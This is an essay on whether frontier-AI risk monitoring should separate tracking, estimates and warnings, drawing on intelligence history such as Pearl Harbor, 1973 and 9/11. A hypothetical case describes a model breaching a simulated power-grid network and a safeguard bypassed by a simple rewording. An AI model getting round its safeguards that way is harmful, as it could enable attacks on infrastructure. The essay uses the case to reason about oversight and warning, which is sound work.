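# Should AI Risk Monitoring Separate Day-to-Day Tracking, Estimates and Urgent Warnings?

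## What are tracking, estimates and warnings?

Intelligence services gather and analyse information about threats so that governments can act on it. They divide this analysis partly by purpose: reporting events as they happen, judging what is likely when the evidence is incomplete, and alerting a particular decision-maker to a danger while there is still time to respond. People who monitor frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have the same three jobs. It is an open question whether they should keep these jobs separate.

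Three kinds of organization do this monitoring. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models, and usually see new abilities or faults before outsiders do. Government safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test and study frontier AI. Forecasting groups, such as the prediction platform Metaculus, collect probability estimates of what AI will do and by when.

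### Three jobs and their deadlines

The CIA web page *What is Intelligence?* (2007) explained the three jobs to the general public. It described current intelligence as "looking at day-to-day events", estimative intelligence as "looking at what might be or what might happen", and warning as giving policymakers notice of urgent matters that may need immediate attention.

Current intelligence, or tracking, starts with what has happened. Its best-known product is the President's Daily Brief. An official description, *What is the PDB?*, calls it a daily summary of information and analysis on national security for the president and key cabinet members and advisers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates and delivers it, with contributions from the CIA and other agencies, and presidents have received some form of it since 1946. Each issue is due on schedule, however much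 or little has happened. The brief contains analysis as well as news, so it doesn't fit the "current" label perfectly, but American Foreign Relations' *Intelligence and Counterintelligence* classes it as current rather than estimative. The same entry notes that the brief tends to get the most attention because it reflects immediate concerns.

An estimate is a judgment about what is probably true or likely to happen when nobody can look up the answer. The main US example is the National Intelligence Estimate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, senior executive officials, congressional committee chairs and senior military officials can request one, and the National Intelligence Council, the group of senior analysts that runs the process, can start one itself. The council first writes terms of reference that set the questions. A drafter then writes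 the text, and experts from the agencies comment on it and meet to debate it. The CIA's clandestine service vets the sources, and a board of senior intelligence officials approves the result. An agency that disagrees can say so in a footnote.

Estimates take time to produce. According to a 2004 Senate report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, an urgent estimate took two or three weeks, an ordinary one four to eight weeks, and the slowest at least two months. A later estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months. A declassified CIA text describes an emergency procedure, limited to drafting and approval, that can be completed within hours. The deadline depends on the date of the decision the estimate is meant to inform. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a participant in the process who insisted that estimates are carefully considered judgements,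 not predictions.

The joint part of the procedure also depends on the agencies taking part. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025, which reduced the number of reports combining the agencies' views. One official told them that the CIA had resumed co-authoring some assessments in recent months.

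A warning is about a danger that requires a decision, and it should go to whoever has the power to make that decision. Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) makes this part of the definition, saying that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and the policymaker knows it is a warning. Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who specialised in warning for three decades, first wrote the book as a classified textbook in the early 1970s. An estimate is still an estimate if nobody reads it, but an ominous phrase deep inside a long factual report hardly counts as a warning by Grabo's test. A warning must also leave enough time to respond. If the response takes three days to organise, a message that arrives two days before the harm is too late.

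| | Question | Usual product | Reader | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | What has happened? | Daily brief, database entry, test result | Anyone who follows the subject; for the President's Daily Brief, the president and senior advisers | The next issue |
| Estimate | What is true or likely? | National Intelligence Estimate, reasoned forecast | Officials preparing a policy or decision | Before that decision: usually weeks or months, sometimes hours |
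| Warning | What danger calls for a decision? | No fixed form: a call, a memo, a passage in another report | The person who can act | Early enough for the action to work |

### Why Grabo kept warning apart from current intelligence

Grabo thought that analysts responsible for warning need to know the older evidence as well as the latest news. They have to keep up with incoming information, and even brief delays have contributed to wrong conclusions. But most crises have roots going back months, and the latest report is often useful only because it fits with something that arrived long before. Preparations for war leave scraps of evidence that look doubtful or even ridiculous when they come in but may matter a great deal later, provided that an analyst has saved them. A report can also be months old when it arrives and still show that the preparations went further than anyone believed. The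 night duty officer may be the most up-to-date person in the building but has probably never seen most of this material.

Daily reports are a poor source of warning. Analysts have to produce good current items for them, so they leave out signs that are weak, contradictory, old or too numerous, and some that are too secret. In Grabo's extreme example, the Cuban missile crisis, US intelligence discovered the Soviet missiles on 15 October 1962, but the usual intelligence publications could not even allude to the discovery in the week before President Kennedy announced it on 22 October.

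Daily publications can also mislead during quiet periods. The last days or weeks before a surprise attack may bring fewer signs than the period before them, and Grabo mentions the complaint that "warning ran out for us" ten days or two weeks before the attack. A daily publication then has little new to print, and its readers and writers may conclude that the threat has eased when the danger is as great as before or growing.

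Grabo allowed for exceptions, such as the Hungarian revolt of 1956, which erupted so suddenly that following the news and watching for danger were nearly the same task. Her argument also rests on long experience and on crises examined afterwards, when it is much easier to tell which scraps of evidence mattered. Still, most of it does not depend on having an enemy, since old evidence can gain meaning and a busy author can drop a weak sign on any subject. The quiet before an attack is harder to apply to AI because it arises partly from deception, though a company that stops publishing test results before a launch could produce the same effect without meaning to deceive anyone.

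In *Warning Intelligence*, a shorter work from 1987, Grabo accepted that current publications and briefings are normally the main way warning information reaches readers, especially as a crisis develops. But she still wanted some analysts who did nothing but examine the signs in depth, free from constant demands for the latest news. Her argument is a much stronger case for giving certain people time and a long memory than for giving warning its own publication.

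### Indicators, indications and two kinds of warning

Grabo insisted on distinguishing indicators from indications, a distinction that outsiders often miss. An indicator is a step that an adversary should or may take before attacking, which warning analysts list in advance. An indication is evidence that the step is actually under way. For example, if the list includes "the other side calls up its reservists", a report that call-up papers arrived in a border town on Tuesday is an indication. The evidence may be a photograph, a fragment of information or the absence of something normal. It may also turn out to be wrong, and Grabo liked the word "indication" because it implies less than certainty.

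Warnings differ in how specific they are. In *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Jack Davis (2003) used "tactical warning" to mean notice of a specific incident, including who will strike, where, when and how. Strategic warning alerts officials to a change in the level or character of a general danger, well before there are signs of any particular incident, so that they can reconsider how well prepared they are. Davis compared it to protecting a house. The owner cannot know when a burglar will come, but can still buy lights, better locks and an alarm, and should buy more if the neighbourhood becomes a more attractive target.

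Grabo used "tactical warning" more narrowly than Davis. Strictly speaking, she reserved it for the moment when the attacking forces are already moving, which makes it a job for commanders and radar operators more than for national intelligence. A warning that named next month's target would be tactical for Davis and probably strategic for her. Davis admitted that his own distinction might be arbitrary. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) found little agreement among US intelligence professionals on what these terms mean and recommended that they phase out "strategic" and "tactical". It proposed three senses of warning instead: a mission, a communication and a mindset. The complaint about muddled vocabulary is fair, but Davis's distinction is worth keeping for AI because it marks a real difference in what the reader has to do, like the difference between buying better locks and calling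 the police.

Warning also differs from the other two jobs in having no product of its own. Jan Goldman, who edited *Anticipating Surprise*, wrote in a note that warning is a function of intelligence and not a definable type of product, so it can appear in current reports, estimates or basic reference work. US military practice follows this view. The Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), a directive amended in 2020, requires the Defense Intelligence Agency to build warning perspectives into current, crisis and strategic intelligence, and the Joint Staff to maintain a small dedicated warning staff.

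### An invented AI case

Suppose a company has a private test of forty tasks. In each task, a model must break into a copy of a power company's control network without human help. The spring model completes six tasks, and the summer model completes twenty-two.

Tracking means recording the model version, the date, the tools and number of attempts allowed, and the rise from six to twenty-two. The entry should appear within a day or so, and its author doesn't need an opinion on whether blackouts are coming.

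Meanwhile, a forecasting group keeps an estimate of the probability that someone will use a publicly available model to cause a blackout in the next twelve months. Its estimate was 4 per cent. Over a fortnight, its members argue about how closely the copy resembles a real network, who would want to attack one, and whether the power companies would notice an intruder, and they raise the estimate to 9 per cent. Both figures mean that the blackout probably will not happen, and an official who reads the new one could reasonably take no action.

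The safety institute's list of indicators has for a year included "a model due for public release completes a full intrusion unaided". The summer result is an indication. The institute could now send a strategic warning to the official responsible for the electricity grid, saying that the general danger has grown, that there is no sign of an attack, and that power companies should bring forward their planned security work.

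The company then publishes no scores for six weeks while it prepares the launch, so a weekly tracker has nothing to report. On a Thursday afternoon, a tester at the institute finds that a simple rewording gets past the safeguard that should block such requests. She recognises the fault from a log entry in April that had seemed too trivial to publish. The company plans to release the model at nine the next morning, so somebody has to tell an official that day, even though the forecast may well still be 9 per cent. This message is a tactical warning. It gives the model, the fault and the release time, and explains that asking the company for a delay is the step that could still help.

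### What "separate" can mean

A proposal to separate the three jobs could involve any of these changes:

- Separate staff, so that the tester who remembers the April log entry does not also have to write the weekly bulletin.
- Separate documents, so that the test score, the forecast and the urgent message reach their readers in different forms and on different schedules.
- Separate thresholds for speaking up, so that the evidence needed to log a score, revise a forecast or telephone an official is not the same.

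An organisation can adopt one kind of separation without the others. The President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Estimates are separate documents, but the CIA has contributed to both. The Pentagon's directive keeps some dedicated warning staff but also spreads warning through the ordinary products. Even a single analyst writing a single report can apply two thresholds, one for what goes into the report and another for what justifies a phone call.

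The doctrine is least settled on thresholds for warning. Grabo described warning as an assessment of probabilities, which brings it close to estimating. Proctor wants a warning mindset that looks at possibilities over probabilities, unlike the usual analytic habit of settling on the most likely outcome. Davis includes both sound estimates that a danger is likely and warnings about dangers that analysts think unlikely but potentially devastating, and he would generally choose topics by the damage they threaten. On his view, a probability of 9 per cent can justify a call on Thursday afternoon if a blackout would be bad enough and a day's delay would do little harm, even though it is far too low to change an estimate's main conclusion.

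## Why do warnings fail when the evidence was available?

For a warning to protect people, someone has to collect the evidence, and an analyst has to recognise that it matters, judge what it means and tell someone with the power to respond. That person then has to believe the warning and act on it in time. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) sets out a shorter list of steps by the defence scholar Thomas Mahnken, who ends by noting that leaders who do act may choose the wrong action. Separate staff, documents or thresholds could fix problems at some of these steps but not others, so it matters which steps failed in past warnings.

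### Collection and recognition: Pearl Harbor

Japan attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. In her history of the attack, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter called the clues to Japan's intentions "signals" and the mass of routine or irrelevant information around them "noise", terms that later writers adopted. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026) point out in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures* that when she said the signals were available, she meant only that they existed somewhere in the communication system, not that anyone had recognised them.

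Copple, drawing largely on Wohlstetter, lists several warning signs before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 27 November the US Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make a "sudden aggressive move in any direction", but naval analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. At 7.02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu saw aircraft approaching, but the duty officer told them to ignore the reading because he thought the planes were American bombers arriving from the mainland.

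Other evidence was missing. The Japanese fleet changed its radio call signs three days after the Navy's warning and then sailed under radio silence, while stations on land sent false messages. Edward Layton, a naval intelligence officer, assumed the carriers were still in home waters. This was mainly a failure to collect evidence, although the silence itself could have been a warning sign.

Noise explains only part of what went wrong. The Army and Navy had separate intelligence staffs watching the same enemy, and neither could see the other's files. The Army's commander in Hawaii knew of the Navy's warning, but his intelligence staff never received it, and the Navy did not tell them about the code burning either. The Army held back a lead about coded phrases in Japanese weather broadcasts, though the lead turned out to be worthless. Both services had orders to protect their sources by telling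 as few people as possible.

### Judgement: Israel in 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israel had many reports of Egyptian preparations and had planned on at least 48 hours' notice to call up its reserves. But its analysts shared the assumption, known as "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack deep into Egypt.

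Israeli intelligence had reasons for the assumption. Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war by bombing the enemy's air force, so Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, watched Egypt's airfields and judged that its air force would not be ready before winter. He didn't know that Egypt had dropped this plan and would send ground forces across the Suez Canal first. Egypt also gave Israel innocent explanations for the activity it could see. It had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, and two days before the attack it publicly released 20,000 reservists. On 5 October, Israel's commanders understood what was happening, and they ordered a partial call-up the next morning, the day the war began.

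Copple describes the Concept as an informal checklist. This should worry anyone who plans to rely on indicators, because Israeli analysts in 1973 watched their list carefully, but it described a different attack. American analysts did no better. A US post-mortem quoted in Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* called their work "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts (1978) attributes the 1973 failure largely to people who disregarded warning signs because finished intelligence had played down the chance of war. He also describes the opposite mistake in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when decision-makers preferred the latest raw reports to refined analysis.

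An earlier false alarm may have made the October failure worse. In May 1973 the Israeli command considered an attack more likely than it later did in October, but no attack came. Betts writes that this false alarm damaged the credibility of David Elazar, the chief of staff, who could then no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers when he was right. Betts's source for Elazar's complaint about this is a personal communication from another scholar, so the account is plausible but not well documented.

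*Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) adds that Israeli leaders did receive warning but were reluctant to act on it, because mobilising would hurt the economy and might prompt Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

Fifty years later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. Israeli intelligence had obtained the attack plan, which it called Jericho Wall, more than a year earlier. Copple reports that officials in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". They thought the operation was beyond Hamas's abilities and implausible given Israel's likely response.

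This account can't yet be checked against a full inquiry. In October 2026 the government had not set up a commission, and *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) described an unresolved dispute over who should appoint its members. The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7* noted that the country still had no independent account. The best substitute comes from Roni Numa, a reserve major general who investigated the failures and blamed reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) also blames technology, along with groupthink and contempt for the enemy, both of which were present in 1973. The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief* reported that the former army chief Herzi Halevi calls the attack a preventable failure and wants a state commission. Most of the evidence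 points to poor judgement, but it's too early to say how much of the blame belongs there and how much to commanders or ministers.

### Communication and belief: a help desk and two "Russia hawks"

The clearest failure of communication in Ikani's article concerns Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and told the US National Security Agency in 2015 what it had found. The agency passed the information to the FBI that summer. The Russians had entered the computers of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the Democratic Party. In September an FBI agent called the committee's switchboard and asked for the cybersecurity team. The committee didn't have one, so the operator transferred him to the help desk.

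The analysts were right about the intruders from the start, and on a later call the agent explained that a group affiliated with Russia was hacking the committee. The employee who took the call doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a brief, unalarming memo. A second, stronger warning, that one of the computers was sending information to Russia, also failed to reach the committee's leaders. The committee began to cooperate fully only in June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails the following month.

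Before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, warnings reached the right people in the European Union. The EU's delegation in Moscow had cautioned in October 2013 that Russia might use Crimea to respond if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU. The EU consulate in Sevastopol reported troop movements in January and February. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, repeatedly warned their colleagues in person, but many EU officials discounted their warnings as coming from "Russia hawks". Several governments' energy ties to Russia also gave them a reason to disagree. Even among 905 international relations scholars polled on the eve of the intervention, only 14 per cent thought it likely.

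### Action: 11 September and the warnings leaders set aside

In the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US intelligence told officials clearly and often that a major al-Qaida attack inside the country was increasingly likely. Many of those officials were convinced that the United States had become much more vulnerable, and studies inside and outside government had begun to recommend tougher checks on air passengers, closer cooperation between intelligence and law enforcement, and stricter enforcement of immigration law. Davis concludes that officials received and believed the agencies' strategic warning, yet the government did not take protective measures that matched the threat. Some observers call this "inconvenient warning", where officials accept that the danger is real, but not firmly enough to take on the expense, public annoyance and bureaucratic fights that a response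 would involve.

Other accounts explain the failure differently. Ikani cites research that leaders had built their security policy around missile defence and were unreceptive to warnings about terrorists. The 9/11 Commission, as Kern and colleagues summarise it, blamed barriers between agencies that kept anyone from connecting separate pieces of information. Davis was writing for a CIA research centre before the commission reported, and his account favours analysts. But he also calls the attack a tactical surprise, which makes the accounts easier to reconcile, since officials knew about the general danger but nobody put together the details of the plot.

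According to Copple's summary, Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett argued in 2013 that US intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They said presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise these warnings because they were pursuing other, sometimes contradictory, policies.

How clear the warnings looked at the time is open to dispute. Research by Jonathan Corrado, the Korea Society's policy director, found that contradicting analysis undercut the warnings about Korea, according to the Society's 2021 summary. A Hoover Institution review of strategic surprise says that US analysts detected a build-up before Tet but dismissed the signs themselves. President Carter and almost all his officials said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan surprised them, and many blamed intelligence.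 CIA's *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* recounts that some intelligence officials replied that the CIA had described the preparations of the forces involved. This reply is not enough by Grabo's test, because a description of divisions getting ready is tracking, and its reader may not realise that anyone expects them to move.

### Degrees of failure

Because of disputes like these, Ikani grades the analysis, the communication of the warning and the political response separately, rather than judging the whole process a success or a failure. The scale has five steps: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure and complete failure.

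| Case | Analysis | Communication | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Covid-19 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| US, Russian interference in 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| EU, Crimea in 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

The grades are one scholar's reading of 23 public records, and Ikani chose the cases to illustrate the method, so the grades are more useful for locating a fault than for ranking governments. They do show why a single verdict can lead to the wrong reform, since better analysts, for example, would not have helped the FBI agent get past the help desk.

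The Covid case also shows that planners can hold on to a fixed assumption without an enemy encouraging it. British planners had long ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks to the country. But their 2018 assessment gave pandemic influenza the highest impact score, five out of five, and newly identified infectious diseases only three. Much of the preparation was for influenza, which spreads less than Covid through people without symptoms and already had antiviral treatments. This mistake is a closer parallel for AI monitoring than the Egyptian army's deception, since a company or safety institute could easily prepare for the wrong kind of model failure without anybody deceiving it.

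For Ikani, a warning can fully succeed even if leaders do not prevent the harm. The US government warned in detail that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, and President Biden's administration accepted the warning, but Russia still invaded. France and Germany remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the faulty US intelligence on Iraq two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had to leave by road.

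### Hindsight and the missing successes

Each of these histories starts from a disaster and works backwards, which makes the important clues easy to pick out. Kern and colleagues tested whether clues become more common before a failure, using declassified US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, the years leading up to the Iranian Revolution and the invasion of Afghanistan. They used software to find messages with unusual meanings, as possible signals, and shifts in the overall pattern of reporting, as possible evidence that analysts might have connected. Neither was consistently more common before the failures than in earlier, quieter periods.

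The test covers only two cases and one department's cables, and how unusual a message looks may not reflect how much it matters. Still, the results weaken the assumption that there is always enough evidence for a competent analyst to find.

The choice of cases causes a second distortion. Davis (2002) observed that neither the CIA's analytic directorate nor its critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings, so analysts learned mostly from failures. Copple writes that for every success like Ukraine there have been dozens of failures, but nobody can know the ratio without such a scorecard. A successful warning can even look like a mistake, because the enemy may cancel a predicted attack once surprise is lost. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), reviewed in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, is one of the few books to study successes and failures together.

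Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a warning service. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every prediction of war that reached him. He reputedly said he had been wrong only twice, but those two errors were the world wars.

### Betts on inevitability, and Davis on damage

Betts thinks the major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He argues that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is too ambiguous for analysts to be certain and reforms made after one disaster fade before the next. After the 1973 war, Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended more room for dissenting opinions, but Copple sees the same faults again in 2023.

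Betts finds a drawback in every popular remedy. When rival experts argue their cases in front of a leader who isn't an expert, the leader has trouble deciding between them. More analysis takes more time to read, and Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read everything relevant to his work. Elazar's experience in 1973 shows the harm that alarming people more readily can do. Betts claims that some failures will always occur, but this doesn't mean that any particular one was unavoidable. His claim is compatible with Halevi's view that Israel could have prevented the failure in 2023.

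Davis accepts that governments can reduce surprise but not eliminate it, so he argues that warning should aim to limit damage. His 2002 paper quotes a working group on intelligence reform that thought it better to be surprised by an attack while well prepared than to expect one and be unprepared.

This only partly answers Betts. Preparations cost money whether or not the danger arrives, and no government can prepare for everything, so someone still has to decide which unlikely threats deserve attention. Leaders must then agree to pay, which Davis says they failed to do before 11 September. He therefore wants policy officials to help with strategic warning from the start, including choosing the topics. That would give them a stake in the result, but it is the opposite of keeping warning staff at a distance from them.

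### Where separation could have helped

Separate thresholds might have helped most in 1973. A large enough force at the canal could have triggered a partial call-up even while Israel's analysts still believed that war was unlikely. Davis blames several well-known failures on the habit of making specific predictions, and his examples include the September 1962 estimate that the Soviet Union would not place nuclear weapons in Cuba. A threshold based on potential damage would have let someone raise the alarm without first overturning that estimate. However, Egypt's yearly exercises could have set off the Israeli alarm repeatedly, with the same loss of credibility that Elazar suffered in May. A lower threshold might also have justified extra guards around Gaza in 2023, but without a proper inquiry nobody can say whether commanders would have sent them.

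A separate warning document could have helped in 2016 and perhaps in 1979. In 2016, an urgent message addressed to a named person, in a form the Democratic National Committee recognised, might have saved months. In 1979, a short statement that analysts expected an invasion of Afghanistan would have been harder to misread than a description of troop preparations.

The case for separate staff is more mixed. At Pearl Harbor, a few analysts with time and access to both services' files might have pieced the evidence together. A new team without that access would only have added a third incomplete file. In 1973, a separate team would have needed to doubt the Concept and to have enough standing to say so. A fixed assumption can also have a simpler remedy, which the people who write the estimates can apply themselves. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged an attack unlikely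 because they assumed that Iraq needed years to recover from its war with Iran, and they rarely examined that assumption. In later guidance, the agency told analysts to state such assumptions openly and list the early signs that would show them to be wrong.

Separating tracking, estimates and urgent warnings would have done little about Japan's radio silence. It might have made the disbelief over Crimea worse, since officials can discount a permanent warning staff as easily as they discounted two ministers with a reputation for worrying. It also wouldn't have produced the response that was missing in 2001. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* recommends making someone, by title, responsible for turning warnings into preventive action. That person would have had a better chance than another analyst of getting airport checks tightened, but would still have had to persuade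 the government to accept the cost and the queues.

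## Does a separate warning office do better than making every analyst responsible?

US intelligence has at various times given the job of warning to a committee, a dedicated staff, a single senior officer and every analyst. The dispute is mainly about whether some people should do nothing but look for danger, or whether the specialists who already follow a country or a weapon should raise the alarm themselves. Several proposals also call for separate warning documents and separate rules for speaking up.

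### From the Watch Committee to the officer for warning

The Watch Committee was formed in 1950, the year North Korea invaded the South. It brought several agencies together to look for signs that the Soviet Union or its allies were about to attack, and in 1954 it gained a full-time staff, the National Indications Center. Grabo was a senior researcher and writer for the committee, so she was defending her own line of work when she argued for analysts who only examined the signs. A new Strategic Warning Staff replaced both bodies in 1975. In 1979 the director of central intelligence, who then ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning for a senior official whose only subject was warning.

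The intelligence community abolished the post around 2011, after about three decades. Proctor notes that the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate also lost its independent deputy for warning.

The reasons for the decision are less clear than its date. It fits the official doctrine that every analyst is a warning analyst. It also came soon after a reorganisation in 2010, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, appointed managers to coordinate collection, analysis and budgets for every region and subject. Christopher Kojm chaired the National Intelligence Council, to which the warning officer had belonged, during those years. *Change and Continuity* (Kojm, 2015), his account of the period, mentions the council's first officers for cyber issues and for technology, but not the loss of the one for warning. The omission suggests that he did not see the loss as one of the big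 changes of his time as chairman.

According to a 2018 RAND study that Proctor cites, roles and guidance meant to fix problems with warning were repeatedly set up, discarded and in some cases brought back. This could mean that the offices failed, or equally that managers lost interest before any office had time to succeed.

### What the 1992 task force found

In 1992 Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence (DCI), asked a five-member task force whether the warning system still made sense after the Soviet Union collapsed. The DCI Task Force heard from forty-seven witnesses for its report, *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992). The CIA released a censored version twenty years later.

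The task force thought the national warning system was "more of an illusion than a reality". The system had no common standards for judging dangers worldwide, and nobody below the director was responsible for the whole. The Defense Department ran a better-organised system, but it could not replace a national one. Apart from watching for a Soviet attack, the agencies had never seriously tried to set up dedicated warning analysis on a global scale. The task force also concluded that "all bureaucratic solutions previously attempted have not worked for the long haul".

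They also believed that every major warning failure of the previous five decades came from poor analysis, and none from a simple lack of information. This sweeping claim rests heavily on what senior intelligence managers told them, and Kern and colleagues' results from diplomatic cables give some reason to doubt it.

The task force's view of the warning officer was mixed. It called the post a "token approach" because the officer had too few staff and no firm authority over the agencies' work. The post had started to look like a substitute for a warning programme, when it should have been the centre of one. Yet readers on the National Security Council staff, in the Defense Department and on the congressional oversight committees repeatedly praised the officer's work as perceptive and generally ahead of emerging threats. Their praise does not prove that the warnings were right, but it is rare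 evidence from outside the intelligence profession.

The agencies' round-the-clock watch centres did less well. They contributed to warning, but day to day they concentrated on current reporting and usually left any warning implicit. The task force made the same complaint about the agencies generally, saying they tended to treat warning as a by-product of other work.

The task force's most important finding on separate staff was that warning analysts and other analysts differ very little in technique. Both groups use the same kinds of sources, the same logic and the same experience of earlier cases. The task force concluded that warning analysts were more likely to notice threatening developments because they set out to look for them, and other analysts mostly did not. If this is right, a warning office needs people assigned to look for threats, but they don't need rare gifts or secret methods.

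The task force therefore wanted ordinary units to keep producing warnings and each major agency to have a small warning group of experienced analysts with direct access to senior managers. The warning officer would become a vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, with a larger staff in the same offices. The groups would meet monthly and produce a warning document each time. Warnings would cover all national security concerns, not just attacks and unstable governments, and the task force thought these concerns might come to include economic competition, energy and the environment. Even so, it expected structural changes to bring only marginal improvements unless the analytic culture changed too.

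### What Gates ordered

Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied that July in *Warning* (1992), a memo to the agency heads. He ordered the small warning groups and gave the officer the larger staff, but he saw no need for another vice chairman.

He also narrowed the subject, which the task force had wanted to widen. He wrote that warning meant sounding an alarm, which was a different function from keeping policymakers informed. Warnings would cover events that might require US forces, even if only to evacuate an embassy, and sudden foreign policy setbacks such as coups, wars between other countries and surges of refugees. They would extend no more than six months ahead.

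The memo then set out how a warning should travel:

1. The warning officer writes a warning report, or an agency's warning group starts one through the officer.
2. The report reaches the director and the heads of the agencies quickly, for example within one or two hours of completion.
3. The agencies send written reactions by a deadline that depends on the urgency, while the director's staff report on what information the agencies are already collecting.
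4. The officer summarises the replies and forwards them to the director.
5. The director decides whether policymakers should see the report, and whether to commission a National Intelligence Estimate on that one danger.
6. If the director does either, the agencies step up collection on the subject.

Gates wanted to avoid many false alarms and to make sure that nobody could ignore a warning. Making every agency answer in writing is a sensible way to do both. The officer could also add a personal assessment when the agencies' joint product seemed incomplete or misleading. But a report went to policymakers only if the director or his deputy approved it, so a director who shared the analysts' mistaken assumption could have stopped the warning at the fifth step.

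The order called for separate staff, documents and a separate threshold, but Gates insisted that the warning system must not be isolated from the rest of the agencies. It also required a review of the system's performance every six months. The memo is good evidence of what Gates wanted, but it cannot show how faithfully the agencies carried out his instructions or whether any warning arrived sooner because of them.

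### Gentry and Gordon's case for specialists

The fullest modern defence of specialised warning comes from John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, in *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), a history of warning institutions in the United States and allied countries. As Proctor lists them, they describe six ways in which countries have organised the work:

- National leaders act as their own warning analysts.
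- Every analyst is a warning analyst.
- A separate organisation is responsible for warning.
- A hybrid organisation does the work.
- The whole government takes part in a warning system.
- There is no effective warning organisation.

The Cipher Brief's review of the book counts five models, perhaps because the last item on Proctor's list is having no model. Gentry and Gordon think the choice of model greatly affects how good a country's warnings are. They say the United States has followed the "every analyst" model since it abolished the post of warning officer, and they strongly criticise that model.

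They treat warning as a core function of intelligence, equal to current and estimative work. Their definition of strategic warning, which Gilmour quotes, also includes a recommendation that leaders consider doing something about the danger. An analyst who is used to describing events may be reluctant to make that recommendation. They also think warning calls for unusual people. They write that virtually all warning specialists believe there is something special about those who do it well, and that few analysts qualify. Gentry also shares Grabo's old worry that current intelligence will crowd out warning if the same people do both.

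This last argument is the weakest, since people often think their own job takes special talent. Proctor points out that neither Grabo nor Gentry and Gordon have shown how the ideal warning analyst differs from any good analyst who has to reason from incomplete evidence. Much more evidence supports the worry about current intelligence, including the task force's description of the watch centres.

Gentry and Gordon don't think a separate office would solve everything either. By Proctor's account, they discuss how dedicated teams face different organisational problems and bad incentives that also make warning hard, and they suggest hybrid arrangements to get the advantages of both approaches. The task force's plan, with specialist groups working beside ordinary units, looks like such a hybrid.

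### The case for ordinary analysts

In guidance quoted by the editor of Davis's 2003 paper, the CIA's analytic directorate defended the "every analyst" doctrine on the grounds that "sound analytic tradecraft is the best assurance of good warning analysis". A specialist who has followed a country's army for ten years knows what its exercises normally look like, has the old reports and can call the right official at the Pentagon. A general warning analyst would have to rely on the specialist for all of this, and the specialist might not be eager to help someone whose job is to find mistakes in the specialist's work.

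Davis argues for keeping warning in ordinary units for much the same reason. Warning analysts benefit from sitting close to colleagues who have the expertise, databases and contacts with policymakers. He wants more analysts with better warning skills, and no additional offices. He also thinks analysts who master the ordinary tools of intelligence regularly make a convincing case about dangers policymakers have overlooked. His example is from the early 1990s, when the United States helped defuse preparations for war between India and Pakistan.

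A separate warning product can also encourage unnecessary warnings. Davis reports that one senior policymaker was indignant about periodic warning lists, which seemed to exist because somebody had to meet a weekly deadline and quota. An office that has to justify itself with a weekly warning will find something to warn about, and its readers will learn to discount its warnings.

Ordinary analysts may also be better placed to deliver a warning. Proctor thinks the best person to do so may be the official's regular intelligence briefer or a trusted member of the official's own circle. Officials may be less willing to listen to a warning officer than to someone they see every morning.

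There is plenty of evidence that treating every analyst as a warning officer works less well in practice. Davis says every analyst probably is one "if intent rather than effect is the standard". He writes that the agencies' staff cuts in the 1990s seemed to reduce strategic warning and other in-depth work much more than current support for policymakers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, leaders moved still more analysts to tactical warning.

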